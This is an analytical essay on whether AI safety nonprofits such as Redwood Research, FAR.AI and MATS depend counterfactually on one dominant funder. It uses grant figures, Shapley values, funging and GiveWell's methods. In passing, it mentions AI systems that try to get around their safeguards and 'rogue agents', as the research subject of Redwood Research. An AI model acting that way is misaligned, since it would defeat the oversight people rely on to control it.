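# Does a nonprofit exist because of one donor? Judging the counterfactual role of a dominant funder in AI safety

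## What does it mean to say an organization exists because of one donor?

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. It includes research on how to test and control AI systems, advice to governments, and programs that train people for both. Nonprofits do much of this work. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, has long given them more money than any other source. It gives on the advice of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organization that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

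People often say that one of these nonprofits, or the whole field, exists because of Moskovitz. Redwood Research, a lab that studies how to keep AI systems in check even when they try to get around their safeguards, is a typical case. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, whether safety infrastructure like Redwood would exist without philanthropic funding. Berger answered that it "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", which leaves open whether another philanthropist would have paid. Smith also wrote that Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get its start, which is a claim about the lab's origin. The technology news site TNW covered the interview under the headline *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026), which is about the lab's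 budget. A reader could conclude from any of these three statements that Redwood exists because of Moskovitz, but only Smith's statement about its origin comes close to supporting that.

### Five meanings

The phrase "exists because of" can carry at least five meanings, and a donor can satisfy one of them without satisfying the rest.

The claim can be about **share**, meaning that the donor paid most of the group's budget. Checking this takes financial records and no guess about what anyone else would have done, but the answer is less clear-cut than it looks. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced in January 2026 that it had secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, and named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Longterm Wiki (2026), a site that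 copies grant records, lists a single grant to FAR.AI from Open Philanthropy, dated September 2025, of $28,675,000 over three years. If that grant is part of the $30 million, one funder committed most of the total, although several contributed. The grant averages about $9.6 million a year, so its share of any one year's budget depends on how much other funding arrives that year.

The other four meanings are counterfactual. They compare what happened with what would have happened if that donor had not given but everything else up to then had been the same.

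**Founding.** Without the donor, nobody would have started the group. Coefficient Giving sometimes tries to start such groups. Luke Muehlhauser, one of its grantmakers, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that staff identify a gap, headhunt a founder for a project to fill it, and help that person get started. Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that for many of its best grants, staff had to recruit a founder or in effect incubate an organization before there was anything to fund. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving opened a standing call for founders, *Project Tailwind* (2026). In such cases, the staff's work may matter as much as the money, so a replacement donor who only wrote checks would not have produced the same group.

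**Survival.** In this sense, a group exists because of one donor if it would have closed without that donor's continued support, however it began. To judge this, one has to compare the least the group can run on with the total of its other income, its reserves and whatever new donors would give. The donor's share of the group's funding is not enough to settle the question.

**Scale and timing.** Without the donor, the group would still exist, but it would be smaller or would have started later. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) ties that growth to a $68 million renewal over three years, more than double what it had given Epoch in the previous four. Epoch was already running, so the renewal affects its size, not its founding. The training program MATS is harder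 to classify. According to Coefficient Giving, its first grant to what became MATS was $250,000 in 2019, when the program was a side project of some students. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and a cohort now has around 100 fellows. That history is about equally consistent with the donor being responsible for MATS's founding, its survival or only its scale, because the students had already started and someone else might or might not have paid for the rest.

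**Direction.** Without the donor, the group would be about the same size but would do different work. Muehlhauser notes that his colleagues often steer and reshape the proposals they receive. Berger has warned his staff against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". This influence doesn't show up in the accounts, and a grantee that learned early which proposals tend to succeed may not notice it either.

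An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a researcher starts a nonprofit, Harbor Lab, which spends $500,000 in its first year. A donor called Alder gives the first $100,000, a fifth of the total. The researcher will not leave her job without it, and no one else will give until the lab exists. Five years later, Alder has moved to other causes. Harbor Lab now spends $5 million a year, of which the Birch Foundation gives $4.5 million, or 90%. A second foundation, Cedar, has studied the lab and is ready to give $4 million if Birch does not, though Cedar would want more theory and less testing of commercial AI models. The lab cannot stay open on less than $2 million.

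Birch provides most of Harbor Lab's funding, but the lab would stay open without it. The lab would have $500,000 from its small donors and $4 million from Cedar. Its budget would fall by a tenth and its work would shift toward theory, so Birch is responsible for that tenth and for a good part of the lab's agenda. Most of Birch's gift frees Cedar to spend its money elsewhere, an effect that grantmakers call funging. The lab would not exist without Alder, although she paid a fifth of one small budget and has given nothing since.

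If Cedar had never heard of the lab, then without Birch the lab would have only $500,000 of the $2 million it needs, and it would close. Harbor Lab's accounts are identical whether or not Cedar has heard of the lab, so nobody could tell from accounts alone whether a group would close without its donor or would have found another within a month.

Alder's claim also has a weakness. If a different researcher would have opened a similar lab two years later, then Alder's $100,000 created this particular lab but only gave the field such a lab two years sooner. People who say that a group would never have existed often mean the legal entity with its name and founder, but then conclude that nobody would have done the work, which is a much larger claim.

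### Who the funders are

"One donor" is also ambiguous, since Coefficient Giving recommends grants and others pay for them. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a small grantmaking platform, reports that Tuna and Moskovitz started Good Ventures in 2011 and that Open Philanthropy grew out of its partnership with GiveWell, a charity evaluator. TNW puts the total directed since 2014 at about $7 billion across all causes, overwhelmingly from the couple's Facebook fortune. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes. Coefficient Giving said it changed its name from Open Philanthropy because it was increasingly working with several donors at once, and Berger's letter reports that donors other than Good Ventures supplied more than $200 million of the $1 billion or more it directed in 2025. A grant from Coefficient Giving is therefore usually, but not always, Moskovitz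 and Tuna's money.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) started in 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its evaluators estimate the value of each additional dollar to each applicant, and software uses their estimates to calculate the grants. Manifund puts SFF's annual totals at $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. In 2026 Moskovitz, the dominant donor to whom SFF was a supposed alternative, joined Tallinn as a second funder. Of the $63.1 million that SFF recommended in that year's main round, Tallinn is to pay $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29.0 million, or nearly half.

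The barrister Natalie Cargill founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018. It mostly advises wealthy people on where to give, but it also runs some funds. The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, and specialized in small grants to individuals and new projects. It gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 and $1.2 million in 2025. It closed in August 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund replaced it.

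The newest large funder is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI. Its money is lab-derived wealth, meaning wealth from shares in AI companies. Moskovitz has some as well, because he was an early investor in Anthropic, according to the New York Times, as relayed by Matrice Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

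### How large the dominance is

The table below uses the figures that Manifund listed on November 1, 2026. Each share is an amount divided by the listed total for its year, about $566 million for 2025 and $1,852 million for 2026.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | Expected 2026, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
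| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation (pooled European fund) | not listed | – | 100 | 5% |
| SFF | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons (new grant process, several donors) | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 2% | 20 | 1% |
| Four smaller funders, with the Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | 7 | 1% | 33 | 2% |

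Manifund warns that many of these numbers are best guesses from public information and that some money appears twice, such as when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organization that makes its own grants. The list also leaves out governments and some smaller foundations.

For 2025 the imprecision hardly matters, because Coefficient Giving directed about two thirds or more of the listed money on all three of the following counts. Manifund's figure of $409 million combines two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one for AI ($324 million) and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly ($85 million). The share is 67% if only the AI fund is counted, and 69% using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding.

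The forecast for 2026 is less certain. Manifund took Longview's $200 million from a hiring page that Longview has since removed. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* had instead doubled the growth in Longview's published total over the first half of the year. That gives about $350 million and lowers Coefficient Giving's share to 50%. The OpenAI Foundation had published no list of its AI grants by November 1, and excluding it raises the share to 62%. The share can also be calculated by donor instead of by grantmaker. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of SFF's main round and tentatively offered about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons. If neither sum is already included in Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, the share from him and Tuna is closer to 56%.

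Coefficient Giving's share of the field is falling even though its funding is growing very fast. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Its share falls in 2026 because funding from other sources is expected to grow even faster. The OpenAI Foundation enters with $250 million, and the remaining funders go from about $157 million to about $602 million, a 3.8-fold increase compared with 2.4-fold for Coefficient Giving. Some of that rise reflects missing data, since $100 million of it comes from Astralis, which has no figure for 2025. The July edition remarked that the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had all been around for a long time, and that AI's rising prominence had not yet brought in much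 money from new converts.

Good Ventures' share of funding across the field is a poor guide to how much any single group relies on it, since some groups take nothing from it and others depend on it. In 2024, groups within its funding scope commonly got around 80% of their funds from it.

The totals do limit how much other donors could have replaced. All the other funders in the table gave about $157 million in 2025. If Coefficient Giving had dropped one group with a $3 million budget, they could have covered it by redirecting about 2% of their giving. To replace everything that Coefficient Giving directed, they would have had to give 3.6 times as much as they did. So even if other donors could have rescued any one small grantee, it doesn't follow that they could have rescued all the grantees together. Whether they could have rescued a single group also depends on its size. The $36.6 million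 grant to Redwood that TNW describes is slightly more than SFF gave to all its grantees in 2025.

### Who needs to know

The question matters to other donors because, if Coefficient Giving will fill whatever gap remains at a group, a smaller gift to that group changes little except who pays. Open Philanthropy argued the reverse in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). It said it could usually point outside donors to opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety, because Good Ventures declines to fund some promising groups and others want only a minority of their money from any single source. Open Philanthropy recruits and advises such donors, so it has an interest in saying this, and the multiple is its own estimate. But its two reasons are specific enough to check, and in giving the first, it concedes that Good Ventures is not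 prepared to fund everything its advisers like.

Grantees care about having several funders partly for security, since a group that depends on one donor can close if that donor changes its mind, and partly for their standing. Open Philanthropy observed that money is less interchangeable in policy work than elsewhere. A right-of-center group benefits from funders who are identifiably right of center, and a group that works on European policy benefits from European funders. When a reader asked why well-regarded groups still had funding gaps, Muehlhauser's reasons included that the groups were trying to diversify and that money from outside Coefficient Giving was scarcer. A high share from one donor may therefore mean that other funders rejected the group, or only that there were few others to ask.

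Critics have used the claim politically. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded with $1 billion. Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk and traced much of their money to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. She concludes that the movement is "a top down one" rather than a grassroots one. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, the movement to which many of these donors belong, replied that the reality is "more fragmented and less sinister". He pointed out that Weiss-Blatt's own map is full of separate university labs, nonprofits and blogs that share a vocabulary but do not necessarily coordinate. He also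 argued that rich people's belief in a risk is no reason to dismiss it.

The two sides are mostly addressing different questions. Weiss-Blatt's evidence is about the share of funding that comes from one donor. "Top down" is a claim about who founded and directs the groups, and tracing dollars cannot establish that, just as Harbor Lab's accounts could not. Adelstein's point about coordination is a fair answer to the claim about direction, but it doesn't address founding, since one donor could have started a hundred groups that never speak to each other. His last remark is sound, but it is about whether the groups are right, which is a separate question.

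Coefficient Giving's account of its role in founding AI safety organizations is closer to its critics' account than to Adelstein's. Berger writes in his letter that it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015 on, but a funder has as much reason to say this as its critics do. He does offer one piece of relevant evidence: very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about rapid AI progress when the grants began. If so, a group that needed money in 2015 had almost nobody else to ask. The case that it owed its founding to Open Philanthropy is therefore stronger than it would be for a group that started in 2026, when the table lists a dozen funders.

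## How much credit is a donor due if others might have paid?

When several funders could have paid for a group, counterfactual reasoning can lead to answers that look absurd, as two invented cases show. In both, a new research group needs $1 million to open and will do 100 units of good if it opens. The units are only for comparing outcomes. Two donors, Dana and Eli, each give $500,000.

Suppose Dana and Eli are both rich, and either would have paid the full $1 million if the other had not donated. Without Dana, the group would still have opened with Eli's money, so Dana's counterfactual effect on the group is 0. Eli's is also 0, even though the two of them paid the whole bill. The group's existence is overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than necessary.

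Suppose instead that Dana and Eli each have only $500,000 and nobody else will help. The group opens only if both give, so each has an effect of 100. Their effects sum to 200, although the group is worth 100.

### The Shapley value

If donors are to share credit, it seems that their shares should add up to what they achieved together. A rule devised by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley has that property. Imagine the donors joining the project one at a time, and note how much each adds to the total on joining. A donor's Shapley value is the average of those additions over every possible order. Two donors can join in only two orders, so:

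Dana's Shapley value = ½ × (value with Dana alone) + ½ × (value with both − value with Eli alone)

If either donor could pay alone, Dana adds 100 when she joins first and 0 when she joins second, which averages 50. If the group needs both donors, she adds 0 when she joins first, because half the money isn't enough, and 100 when she joins second. Her average is again 50, and Eli's is also 50 in both cases.

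This formula is the only one that meets four requirements. The credits must sum to the total. Two donors who are interchangeable must get the same credit. A donor who adds nothing to any combination of the others must get none. And a donor's credit for two separate projects combined must equal the sum of her credits for each.

An even split may be fair to Dana and Eli, but it doesn't show whether the group depends on them. Dana's Shapley value is 50 whether or not Eli could have paid alone. Yet her withdrawal would have done the group no harm if he could, and would have shut it down if he couldn't.

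A donor's credit also depends on who counts as a party. In the case where either donor could pay alone, we can also count the group's founder, without whom there is nothing to fund. The founder adds 100 whenever at least one donor has joined before her, which happens in two thirds of the orders, so she gets 66.7 and each donor gets 16.7. With ten willing donors, she gets 90.9 and each donor gets 0.9, which fits the common-sense view that a donor matters less when there are many others to ask.

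A less welcome result is that the split depends on how the parties are counted. One founder and one indispensable donor get 50 each. Suppose the donor is a foundation that gives on the advice of a separate grantmaking organization, as Good Ventures does with Coefficient Giving. If both are indispensable and are counted separately, the founder, the foundation and the grantmaker get 33.3 each. The funders' side now has 66.7 instead of 50, though nobody has done anything different.

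Calculating Shapley values also takes more guesswork than estimating one donor's counterfactual effect, which only requires estimating what would have happened without that donor. With ten donors, the Shapley calculation requires an estimate of what each of the 1,024 possible combinations of them would have achieved.

### The dispute over double counting

People in the effective altruism movement have argued about these two measures for years, mainly because organizations that use the counterfactual can each claim the same result. Suppose a woman hears about effective charities from one group, signs the pledges of two others, and gives $1,000 to a charity that a fourth group recommends. If each group spent $500 to reach her, each can report raising $2 for every $1 it spent, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. Similarly, in AI safety, a lab's founder, the training program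 where she met her colleagues and the donor who paid the first salaries may all say truthfully that the lab would not exist without them.

*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* defends the counterfactual against this charge. In its example, Victoria gives $1 million to effective animal charities. She would not have done so without Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, or without Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities. Each of the three has an effect of $1 million, and so do all three together. Victoria's effect is the difference between the actual world and one in which she does not give but the two organizations still exist, while the joint effect is the difference between the actual world and one in which none of the three acts. Because these are different comparisons, on this view it is a mistake to add up the individual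 effects and expect the total to equal the joint effect.

That reply is logically sound, but funders use these figures to decide where to give. One reader of the essay answered with a case in which two donors have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and do 10 units each. If each donor expects the other to give to P, each calculates that giving to P will add 15 units and giving elsewhere only 10. Both give to P, which produces 15 units, when funding Q and R would have produced 20. If they used Shapley values instead, each would get credit for 7.5 units for P and 10 for Q or R, so they would fund Q and R.

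The essay's author replied that a donor who calculates properly will include her effect on the other donor. If she can persuade him to leave P with her, the move gains 5 units, so it is the better choice on a counterfactual calculation. The reader accepted this in theory but said that organizations don't calculate that way in practice. The two positions are compatible, because the trap comes from using a rough counterfactual that holds everyone else's behavior fixed.

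A rough use of Shapley values can also lead donors to the wrong choice. Suppose one donor has already paid $1,000 toward P and cannot get it back. A second donor can complete P and produce 15 units, or fund Q and produce 10. If she credits herself with half of P's value, or 7.5 units, she will choose Q, and the world will be 5 units worse off. The same exchange included a more extreme example, in which a $2 contribution enables a project to produce $1 billion of benefits. A donor who claims a billionth of the credit will count $1 of benefit against $2 of cost and refuse.

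Defenders of the Shapley value say that this misapplies it. Once a payment has been made, they treat it as fixed, so only one party still has a decision to make. With a single party, the Shapley value equals the counterfactual value. So the two sides mostly disagree about which of the other funders' decisions are still open. Large funders deal with each other year after year, and if they all treat early commitments as fixed, each has a reason to commit first to its own favorite project and leave the others to pay for everything else. This gives funders who can talk to each other a good reason to agree on shares.

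When other donors' plans are settled or out of her control, a donor should calculate the counterfactual, because only that measures what her own money will change. The claim that a nonprofit exists because of Moskovitz is also counterfactual. Shapley values are better suited to dividing credit or shared costs.

### Funging, leverage and GiveWell's three methods

An estimate of a donor's counterfactual impact is only as good as its account of how other donors would have reacted if that donor had given nothing. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* warns against assuming that everyone else would have behaved exactly as before.

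Its examples use the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that pays for mosquito nets. If AMF commits $1 million to a distribution and the Gates Foundation adds $400,000 because of it, AMF has leverage. The effect of AMF's $1 million is then $1.4 million of nets minus the good the $400,000 would have done elsewhere. Suppose instead that the British aid department would have given $500,000 if AMF had given nothing. AMF's gift then partly replaces the department's, which is called funging. The effect is $500,000 of nets plus whatever good the department did with the $500,000 it kept. If money does half as much good elsewhere as it does in nets, AMF's $1 million has the effect of $1.2 million of nets with leverage and $750,000 with funging.

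GiveWell has used three methods to account for this, and in 2018 it compared them on a hypothetical program. A charity spends $5,000 on magic pills, which leads the government to spend $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives. Without the program, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives.

Suppose a charity and a government each spend $5,000 and together save 1,000 lives. In 2011, GiveWell counted all costs, whoever paid them, which gives $10 a life. From 2014 to 2016, it counted the government's $5,000 as $2,500, because that money would otherwise have done half as much good per dollar. This gives $7.50 a life. Since late 2017, it has counted only the charity's $5,000 and subtracted the 250 lives the government would have saved anyway, which gives 750 lives at about $6.67 each. GiveWell prefers this method because it comes closest to measuring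 what the charity's money changed.

The last method is a plain counterfactual, so it allows double counting. The government can also say that its $5,000 saved 750 more lives than it would have elsewhere, since the pills save nobody without the distribution. The two payers then report 1,500 lives from a program that saved 1,000. Shapley values would credit the charity with 375 lives and the government with 625. But if the charity could save 500 lives by spending its $5,000 elsewhere, comparing 500 with 375 would lead it to drop the pills. It would then save 500 lives and the government 250, a total of 750 instead of 1,000. A careful user of Shapley values would include the other program in the calculation, which raises the charity's value to 625 and leads to the right choice. GiveWell's method leads to the same choice more directly, by comparing 750 with 500.

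In the magic pills example everyone knows what the government would have done. In real cases GiveWell estimates the probability that another funder would have paid and the value of what that funder does with its money instead. Its staff routinely ask whether another funder would step in, whether the program would go unfunded, and whether it would reach fewer people (GiveWell 2021). In 2018 it estimated a roughly 70% chance that the next malaria-prevention program for children would go unfunded without its recommended charity. For the next distribution of nets it estimated about 40%, because more funders pay for nets. Adjusting for leverage and funging doubled GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimate for one deworming charity, which drew in government money and donated drugs, and cut its estimate for AMF by a fifth.

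GiveWell's *The fungibility question*, from 2024, applies the method to two places. It estimated the chance that one of the two big international malaria funders would pay for a preventive program if GiveWell did not at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. If GiveWell did pay, it estimated, the money these funders kept would do about 14% as much good as the program. On those figures alone, a gift keeps about 83% of its face value in Sokoto and 44% in Togo. GiveWell's full estimates differ by more, with the program doing about 30 times as much good per dollar as cash transfers in Sokoto and about 11 times as much in Togo. The chance that another funder would pay explains a large part of that gap, and other differences between the two places must explain the rest.

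A GiveWell employee told a reader that probabilities such as 20% are "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell publishes ranges around them and has occasionally checked what happened to programs that it or its charities did not fund. GiveWell's *What Happened in Areas Where AMF Considered Funding a Distribution* (2016) follows up five cases in which AMF discussed paying for nets but did not.

Other funders committed money in all five cases, but seldom on time. In Nigeria they filled the gap within a couple of months. Senegal waited about six months. Sierra Leone waited six to nine, so workers there had to hand out nets during an Ebola outbreak. Togo waited at least 18 months. Cameroon's distribution was about three years late and still had not happened when GiveWell wrote; malaria cases had risen there in 2015, which one expert attributed to old nets wearing out. The sample is small, and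 GiveWell had not established that lack of money caused every delay. Still, someone who asked only whether another funder eventually paid would have concluded that AMF's money made no difference, and would have missed most of the harm. A funding delay is worse for a nonprofit with salaries to pay than for a net distribution, because after six months without money the nonprofit may have no staff left.

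GiveWell acknowledges that its model covers only the short run. A donor who pays to show that a new idea works may lead governments to fund it years later, and GiveWell accounts for that by judgment, outside the model. This omission matters a good deal for AI safety groups, since a first grant that gives an unknown team two years of results to show can be the reason later donors fund it.

### Responsibility for a group and the good a donor adds

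For example, donor A might fund a group worth 100 units. If A had not funded it, A would have made its next-best grant, worth 60 units. Donor B would have funded the group instead with probability 0.4, giving up a grant worth 50 units.

With A's grant, the total is 150: 100 from the group and 50 from B's other grant. Without A's grant, the expected total is 130: 60 from A's other grant, 40 from the 40% chance that B funds the group (0.4 × 100), and 30 from the 60% chance that B makes its other grant instead (0.6 × 50). A is 60% responsible for the group's existence, in the sense that there was a 60% chance it would not have existed without A, but A's grant adds only 20 units of expected good.

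The 20 units are 60 + 20 − 60. A's grant is worth 60 units for the chance that nobody else would have paid, plus 20 (0.4 × 50) for the chance that it left B free to fund something else. The 60 subtracted is the value of the other grant A gave up. The table shows how the result changes with the chance that B would have paid.

| Chance that B steps in | A's responsibility for the group | Total with A's grant | Expected total without it | Good that A adds |
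|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 150 | 110 | 40 |
| 40% | 60% | 150 | 130 | 20 |
| 80% | 20% | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 150 | 160 | −10 |

Even if the group would certainly have closed without A, the grant adds only 40 units, because A had other good uses for the money. If B was certain to pay, A made the world slightly worse by paying first.

The value of B's other grant matters as much as the probability. If B would leave its money in the bank when A funds the group, A's grant adds nothing, although A is still 60% responsible for the group. If B's other grant is worth 90, A adds 36. To know whether its grant was wise, a grantmaker therefore needs to judge how well the other funder would spend the money elsewhere, as well as whether it would have paid. There is some reason to think the higher figure is realistic in AI safety. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*,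 a post from December 2024, estimated that groups outside Good Ventures' scope had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high in SFF's latest round. If so, a dollar that Good Ventures freed at another fund could do more good than Good Ventures' own next dollar.

The same calculation can include delay. Suppose B would have come a year late, when the group had lost its best people and was worth only 70. The expected total without A falls from 130 to 118, and A's contribution rises from 20 to 32. A's responsibility for the group existing at all stays at 60%.

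The 60% reflects our uncertainty, since in any one case A was either indispensable or unnecessary, depending on whether B would have paid. The figure can be checked only across many similar groups, about six in ten of which should close or never open if A doesn't fund them. Even then, the 40% chance that B would pay applies to one group at a time, and it would be far too high if A dropped many at once.

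### How a large donor's rules change the sums

So far A has had to guess what B, a stranger, will do. A dominant funder can also influence other donors, because they watch it and respond to its rules. In 2015, Good Ventures could have filled all the funding gaps of GiveWell's recommended charities by itself. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) explained why it should not. GiveWell would have had to stop recommending those charities to the public, and the charities would have lost tens of millions of dollars a year from individuals, a sum GiveWell expected to grow.

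GiveWell considered three alternatives. Good Ventures could wait for individuals to give and then fill the remaining gap, which GiveWell called funging. It could match individuals' gifts dollar for dollar. Or it could commit to giving a fixed fair share of each gap regardless of what others gave, which GiveWell called splitting.

The economist S. Nageeb Ali discussed a compromise when advising GiveWell, which published its notes as *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016). The large donor gives half, waits for individuals to give, then fills part of the remaining gap. The table compares all four approaches for a group that needs $1 million, in a year when the other donors give only $400,000. Under every approach, the large donor gives $500,000 if the others together give $500,000.

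| The large donor's rule | It gives | Group's income | What the missing $100,000 costs the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill whatever gap remains | $600,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Give half, then fill half of the rest | $550,000 | $950,000 | $50,000 |
| Give half, whatever others do | $500,000 | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Match others dollar for dollar | $400,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |

In an ordinary year, the group's accounts show half the money coming from the large donor and half from small donors, whichever rule the large donor follows. But depending on that rule, a small donor's gift of $100,000 can add anything from nothing to $200,000 to the group's funds. An outsider therefore can't work out what the small donors contribute from the accounts alone, and has to find out the large donor's rule.

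If the large donor always fills the gap, small donors have no reason to give to that group except to save the large donor money. Ali expected them to notice this eventually because, he said, people in experiments don't react immediately when their incentives change, but over time they move toward what theory predicts. Economists have measured how much real donors pull back, and the results vary by setting. Matching has the opposite fault, since it lets individuals decide where the large donor's money goes. Ali had not heard of splitting before and knew of no research on it, but he thought it was defensible because it gives other donors a clear target without negotiating with each of them.

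GiveWell chose splitting, except that Good Ventures would cover the most urgent needs in full. Those needs came to $24.9 million, while half of the total need that cleared GiveWell's standard and suited individual donors came to about $44.4 million. GiveWell recommended that Good Ventures give the larger of the two sums. It thought 50% was reasonable for one big donor with strong convictions. It also liked that 50% was obviously a round number, so nobody would mistake it for a forecast of what individuals would give.

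#### Splitting over several years

The rule had a flaw that showed up only over several years. Suppose a charity has a funding gap that carries over to next year if it isn't filled, and a small donor gives $100 toward it. Next year's gap is $100 smaller, so the large donor, who pays half of the gap, gives $50 less. The following year it gives $25 less, and the year after that $12.50 less. After these three years, the small donor's $100 has raised the charity's total income by only $12.50, and the large donor has kept the other $87.50. This is Ali's compromise spread over time, since each year's split fills half of the gap left by the previous one.

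Because some opportunities expire, a small donor's gift keeps part of its effect. If a fraction x of the unmet need disappears each year before the large donor returns, the $100 gift adds 2x/(1 + x) of its face value: $18 if a tenth of the need expires each year, $40 if a quarter does, and $67 if half does. The promise that a split leaves small donors' gifts intact is therefore nearly true for needs that arise and vanish within a year, but mostly false for a charity that can postpone its plans. A large donor could fix this by paying half of only the new needs each year, but that would leave more of the old ones unmet.

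Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, criticized the rule for a different reason. He found it troubling for a donor to hold back from excellent charities in order to pay no more than its fair share, and asked what beliefs could justify it. One possible belief he considered was that Good Ventures' last dollar would do more good than a dollar given to GiveWell's top charities. If so, small donors should be glad to be funged, because a $100 gift that freed $100 at Good Ventures would do more good than the donor expected. Funging makes a donor less responsible for the group she gave to, but whether it makes her gift less valuable depends on where the freed money goes.

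Good Ventures dropped the 2015 rule the next year. Since then, it has based its budget for GiveWell's charities on its own total giving and priorities, not on the size of the charities' funding gaps.

#### Target shares in AI safety

Open Philanthropy never had such an exact formula for the groups it funds directly. In 2017 it typically tried to provide less than half of a group's income, but it made many exceptions and in some cases supplied 95%. It sometimes estimated how much money a group could hope to attract from like-minded funders, calculated its own share of that money, and paid the same share of the group's needs, often around two thirds.

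Some grantees also aim to get only a minority of their money from any one source. Coefficient Giving pointed out in 2025 that such a target can work as an implicit match, where $1 from another funder brings in about $1 from Good Ventures. It has also sometimes offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors.

The size of an implicit match depends on the largest share of its budget that a group will accept from one donor. If that share is s, each outside dollar allows the donor to give up to s/(1 − s) more, which is $1 when the cap is half, $2 when it is two thirds, and $4 when it is 80%. These are upper limits, because the match happens only if the group can use more money, the large donor wants to give more than the cap allows, and both treat the cap as binding. Open Philanthropy's exceptions suggest that caps were often flexible, in which case an outside dollar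 unlocked less. If a group gets 80% of its budget from Good Ventures because nobody else has offered, it has no cap, so there is no implicit match.

Where a cap does bind, the gifts are jointly necessary, as when Dana and Eli each had only half the money. An outside donor who gives $1 raises the group's income by $2, because Good Ventures adds a matching dollar. Both donors can claim that matching dollar, since it would be missing without either of them. SFF's matching pledges create the same overlap openly. If the outside donor left, the group would have to turn down money from Good Ventures or drop its target, and most groups facing closure would presumably drop the target. So even if a match multiplies gifts in good years, it may be a poor guide to what happens in a crisis.

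All these rules also assume that the large donor knows about the group being funded. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* points out that Open Philanthropy had more money than staff time and could easily miss new organizations that needed less than $250,000. A gift to a group that the large donor has never heard of cannot replace money that the large donor would have given. Small donors are therefore more believable when they claim to have founded a group than when they claim to sustain one that Good Ventures already funds.

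### Money that might never be spent

Funging preserves value only if the donor with the freed money spends it. *Calculating how much small donors funge with money that will never be spent*, a 2022 post, considers the case where that donor may not. It assumes that money is no longer useful to philanthropists once artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, arrives. When a small donor gives $1 to a charity that a large funder would have funded anyway, the large funder has $1 more to spend later. If that funder gives away its fortune at a steady pace over 20 years and AGI arrives after 8, it will have spent only 40% of the freed dollar, so the small donor's gift is worth 40 cents.

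The post averaged this over a range of spending rates and arrival dates, using Open Philanthropy's giving to global health as the example. Under Metaculus forecasts at the time, which gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and 50% by 2039, a fully funged gift was worth 55% of its apparent value. Under an earlier timeline, with a 25% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2030, it was worth about 35%. One commenter objected that AGI might transform the economy slowly, so money could still be useful for years afterward. Allowing for that raised the result by about five percentage points.

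In the example of donors A and B, this favors A. A's next-best grant counts for 60 units only if A would otherwise have made it. If A would instead have kept the money, with a 55% chance of spending it equally well in time, the forgone grant is worth 33 units, and A's support for the group adds 47 units instead of 20. A rich foundation that would otherwise have saved its money therefore gives up less by funding a group than one that would have funded another group at once, but it is no more responsible for the group's existence.

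The 2022 spending rates are out of date. GiveWell reported that Coefficient Giving had committed $175 million to its recommendations for 2026, partly because Good Ventures wanted to spend its assets more quickly. Coefficient Giving later raised that year's allocation to $1 billion, as *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* discusses. But the model depends only on the ratio between the time until AGI and the time the funder needs to spend its fortune, so its result doesn't change if a funder halves its spending period while its estimate of the time left also halves.

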